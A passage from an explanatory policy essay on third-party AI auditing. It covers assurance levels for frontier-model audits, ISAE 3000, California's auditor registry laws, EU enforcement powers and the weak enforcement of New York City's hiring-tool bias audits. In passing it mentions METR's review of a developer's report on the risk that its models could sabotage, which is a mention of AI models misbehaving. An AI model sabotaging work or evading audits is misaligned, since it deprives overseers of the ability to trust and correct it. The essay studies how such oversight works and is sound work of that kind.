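| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through an API, and a few internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities and glaring gaps in safeguards | The company's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Partial access to the inside of key systems, samples of logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Negligence and cherry-picked test results | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
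| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, any process or decision, and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, and large training runs that the company did not disclose | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Nobody has invented an entirely new way to evade the checks |

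Suppose a developer claims that it never runs a model internally with the safeguards removed. At AAL-1, the auditor would mostly rely on a written statement from the company. At AAL-2, the auditor would interview staff and compare the claim with samples of the company's computing records. At AAL-3, the auditor would track how the company used its computing power over several years. At AAL-4, the auditor would consider that records might be forged, and so would also check the hardware and visit unannounced.

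In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-1 was already achievable and that, with investment, AAL-2 might be achievable by the middle of the year. They considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

The levels usefully make an auditor's assumptions visible, but "moderate" and "high" have the same weakness as a forensic examiner's "strong support". Nobody has measured how often conclusions at each level are right. A developer could test this by planting ten faults in a practice system and having separate teams audit it at AAL-1 and AAL-2. If both teams found four, the extra access would not have been worth the money.

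At the end of 2025, practice fell well short of these proposals. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Developers' reports often omitted the methods and sometimes did not name the evaluator. Most assessments examined a model at a single point in time and covered little of how the company made decisions. The contracts were usually confidential. Participation was voluntary, and evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits to reach AAL-1. Several of the paper's authors work for METR and other organisations that carry out such assessments, so they may gain if demand for assessments grows.

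### Does the framework already exist?

Shea Brown, who runs the AI audit firm BABL AI, thinks much of this institution-building is unnecessary. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026) points to ISAE 3000, an IAASB standard for examining things other than past financial statements, which already covers independence, evidence, professional scepticism and the form of the report. Another standard, ISQM 1, covers an audit firm's quality control. BABL AI sells audits under ISAE 3000, so Brown has a commercial interest in that standard becoming the norm.

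ISAE 3000 separates five roles: those who are responsible for the subject of the audit, measure it, commission the audit, give the opinion, and rely on that opinion. In the chatbot audit, the lender is responsible for the system and hired Marsh to audit it, and the lender's customers may rely on the result. Because Marsh measured the error rate herself, the audit was a direct engagement under the standard. If the lender had measured the rate and Marsh had checked its work, it would have been an attestation engagement.

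The practitioner can offer reasonable assurance, which is a positive opinion, or limited assurance, which is only a report of whether they found anything to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for AAL-1, that auditors "found no evidence" of a dangerous ability, is cautious in the same way as limited assurance.

The standard also requires suitable criteria, which must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A lender's claim that "our chatbot is reliable" fails this test, but it may pass if the lender changes it to "fewer than 3% of conversations contain a serious error" and defines "serious". Most AI auditors have to write their own criteria, so they must also judge whether those criteria are suitable.

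Brown's best evidence comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms. The European Commission modelled its audit method on ISAE 3000 and asked for reasonable assurance. According to Brown, the framework worked, and the large accounting firms could handle questions about procedure, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. They had more difficulty judging how the algorithms behaved, because there were hardly any criteria for doing so, and each firm had to develop its own from the text of the law.

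Brown also lists problems that the standard does not solve for AI, including how many outputs make a sufficient sample and who has both audit training and technical skill. Auditors can answer much of the sampling question with ordinary statistics once somebody has defined an error and decided how rare it must be. Defining the error is harder, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains very difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors intend.

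Brown agrees with Brundage and colleagues that good criteria are scarce. Brown also argues persuasively that AI auditors need not reinvent the rules on independence and reporting. But someone has to inspect auditors' files to check that they follow a standard. Brown says the practitioner would "ideally" work within a regulated profession, but many AI auditors are not accountants and belong to no such profession. They can adopt every rule in ISAE 3000 and still have nobody to answer to if they break one.

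### Internal auditors and management certificates

A developer could also employ its own auditors. Gomez, Buick and colleagues propose an internal audit function for frontier AI companies, whose staff would examine the company's controls separately from the teams that build its products. Internal auditors can look at a system in the week it changes, and the company can show them secrets that it would hesitate to show an outsider. They might also have found unread logs sooner.

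But internal auditors depend on their employer for pay and promotion. Brundage and colleagues think internal audits alone can't give outsiders credible assurance because they depend too much on the company. Internal audits would still make external audits cheaper and better, since an outside auditor could retest a sample of the internal team's work instead of starting from scratch.

Outside certifiers assess organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. They check whether an organisation has suitable policies, responsibilities, risk management and records. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, already sets requirements for the certifiers themselves. However, as Brown points out, an organisation with excellent paperwork can still use a biased hiring model. Similarly, the lender could hold a certificate while its chatbot made serious errors in 8% of conversations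 about missed payments.

### Who may call themselves an AI auditor?

Britain is trying to establish an AI auditing profession before regulating it. In September 2025 the government published a roadmap for independent AI assurance, with £11 million for an innovation fund. Brown reports that the government also convened a group to lay the foundations of a profession, including a code of ethics and a skills framework. Neither the code nor the framework would by itself allow anyone to stop a bad auditor from practising.

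California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes them as the first American rules on who may conduct AI audits. One of the laws, AB 1405, requires anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit in the state to register with a government agency from January 2029. The registry is due to open in 2027.

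Registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. They may not evaluate their own earlier work, or take a job in which a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was materially responsible for its subject at the client within the past 12 months. The agency can investigate alleged violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the state's attorney general. Licensed accountants in good standing count as meeting some of the requirements, and their existing board coordinates enforcement against them, which is close to what Brown would want.

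To register, an auditor supplies a description of its services, its procedures and any certifications it holds. It does not have to pass an examination. No company has to commission an audit. The law covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so Marsh's test of an accuracy claim would probably fall outside it.

The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), which must show the agency that they have expertise in assessing AI risks. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, the court may treat an audit under this law as relevant but not conclusive. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed and promotes the IVO model, sponsored the bill.

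Fathom (2026) describes a model in which a state sets safety goals, IVOs compete to devise ways of checking whether products meet them, and companies choose whether to have theirs verified. Virginia ordered a feasibility study of this model in April, and Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot programme in May. In July two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would license verifiers of frontier models and let the government revoke a licence if a verifier's work proved unreliable in practice.

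Revocation is a real punishment, but results are a slow guide to a verifier's quality when disasters are rare. Suppose a lax verifier approves ten companies, each with a 1% chance of a catastrophe in any year. If the risks are independent, its chance of a clean record over five years is:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

Companies would have a reason to prefer a lax verifier, because its approval would be easier to get. So the government would have to inspect verifiers' files and repeat some of their tests without waiting for a disaster. Fathom itself wants the bill to give the government more ways to act early.

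The European Union has given strong powers to a public body instead. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as the LLM behind the lender's chatbot. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access through an API or to the source code. It can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, and can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer cannot choose a more lenient enforcer. But these powers apply to developers, and they do not make anybody responsible for inspecting a private auditor's work.

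### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City already makes some audits compulsory, with little supervision. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool.

The audit compares how candidates of different sexes and races fare. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%. Dividing each group's rate by the highest gives its impact ratio:

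0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no such threshold. According to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the city's guidance says that employers need not act on the results, although they can still face claims under other discrimination laws.

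Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits, in 44 reports, published by early November 2024. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some candidates. Suppose another 30 people applied in the example without stating their sex, and all were women. If the tool rejected all 30, the selection rate for women would be 40 out of 130, and the impact ratio about 0.62. If it advanced all 30, the ratio would be about 1.08. A published ratio of 0.8 may therefore be far from the true one. Under the extreme assumption that all the missing candidates belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could examine might have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing candidates had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

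The law lets auditors use test data when there are too few real records. Some auditors gave invented candidates scores from a random number generator. Random scores will treat every group about equally whatever the hiring tool does, so these audits cannot detect bias in the tool. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, and an employer can publish an audit that contains no data on its own candidates. These weaknesses matter more than typing errors because many audits with them still followed the rules.

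In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. The students found only 18 reports and 13 notices. Some of the other employers may not have used a tool the law covers, so missing documents do not prove a violation. An employer largely decides for itself whether the law applies. If it says that the recruiter's impression counts for more than the tool's score, it may need no audit, even if a competitor using the same software does.

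RICS also lets firms decide whether their use of AI is material, but its tribunal can overrule them. New York could have required employers to file a short explanation of why a tool was not covered, which an inspector could check. Without that requirement, employers have an incentive to publish nothing. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, whereas a published audit that shows a low impact ratio might help a candidate bring a much more expensive lawsuit.

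The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same set. They also rang the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

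Some of the 17 possible violations concerned the auditors' independence, which a job candidate could hardly have checked from a summary. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations before anyone complains. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

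The department has since gained a new commissioner and a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) expects wider investigations and mentions Local Law 144, but all the penalties it describes arose under other laws. Connecticut drew on New York's law for its own rules on hiring tools but chose to require disclosure instead of bias audits, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

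New York's experience is strong evidence against requiring audits and leaving the rest to employers, auditors and complaints. It is weaker evidence against AI auditing in general, because the city never combined the audits with a pass mark and regular inspection. The Comptroller's more careful review of the same 32 companies found many more problems, which suggests that inspection would have made a difference.

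### Would AI auditing repeat the failures of financial auditing?

Financial auditing is an imperfect model. Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, both collapsed after their auditors had approved false accounts for years. Enron's collapse led Congress to create the PCAOB to oversee auditors. Germany already had a public body overseeing auditors when Wirecard collapsed in 2020, so oversight does not prevent every audit failure.

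Critics can trace much of the trouble to clients choosing and paying their auditors. An auditor who reports bad news may lose next year's fee. One firm that audited hiring tools in New York published its results as passes, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which it had failed a tool. The firm may have been lenient, but employers may also have kept bad results private.

Brundage and colleagues accept the criticism. They would ban fees that depend on the result, require disclosure of financial ties, separate auditing from consulting and limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. In other fields, that limit is typically 10% or 15%. It would be hard to meet here because there are so few frontier developers. An audit firm with six equally large clients gets nearly 17% of its income from each, and it would need at least 11 to bring every share below 10%. Auditing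 other kinds of company would help, but some of the most specialised firms have little to offer them.

A better remedy is to stop developers from choosing their auditors and paying them directly. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an overseer could assign each developer an auditor. Brundage and colleagues would require payment from another source at AAL-3 and above, and wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Changing who pays would not be enough if developers could still refuse access to a critical auditor. Brundage and colleagues would therefore have auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds information without good reason, as financial auditors can.

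Audits can also become box-ticking. If the rules fix one measure, companies will improve that measure whether or not the system gets safer. New York's impact ratio was precisely defined, but an auditor could calculate it even from random numbers. Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals fixed and let auditors choose and change their methods. They admit that with too much flexibility, a developer can look for an auditor whose methods favour its system. Requiring every auditor to run a minimum set of tests, with freedom to add others, would limit both problems.

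The public may also believe that an audit proves more than it does. Gerchick and colleagues quote early news reports that New York's law would make companies prove their hiring software was free from racial and gender bias. Assurance levels are meant to prevent this kind of misunderstanding, but a customer who sees "audited" on a website may never learn that the audit was at AAL-1. A short statement of what the auditor did not check would probably help more than the assurance level.

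The realistic alternatives also have faults. Companies that assess themselves have an even greater conflict of interest than auditors they pay. Government testers do not depend on a developer's fees, and British and American institutes have found problems that developers fixed before release. But governments struggle to hire enough specialists. Brundage and colleagues therefore want private auditors under a public overseer like the PCAOB, with the power to inspect their work and revoke their accreditation.

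Such an overseer could have a second auditor repeat a randomly chosen tenth of audits, with the same access and without seeing the first auditor's conclusion, and publish how often the two agreed. Frequent disagreement would show that a developer's result depended on which auditor it got, though agreement would not prove the auditors right. The overseer could also review the files from the disputed audits first.
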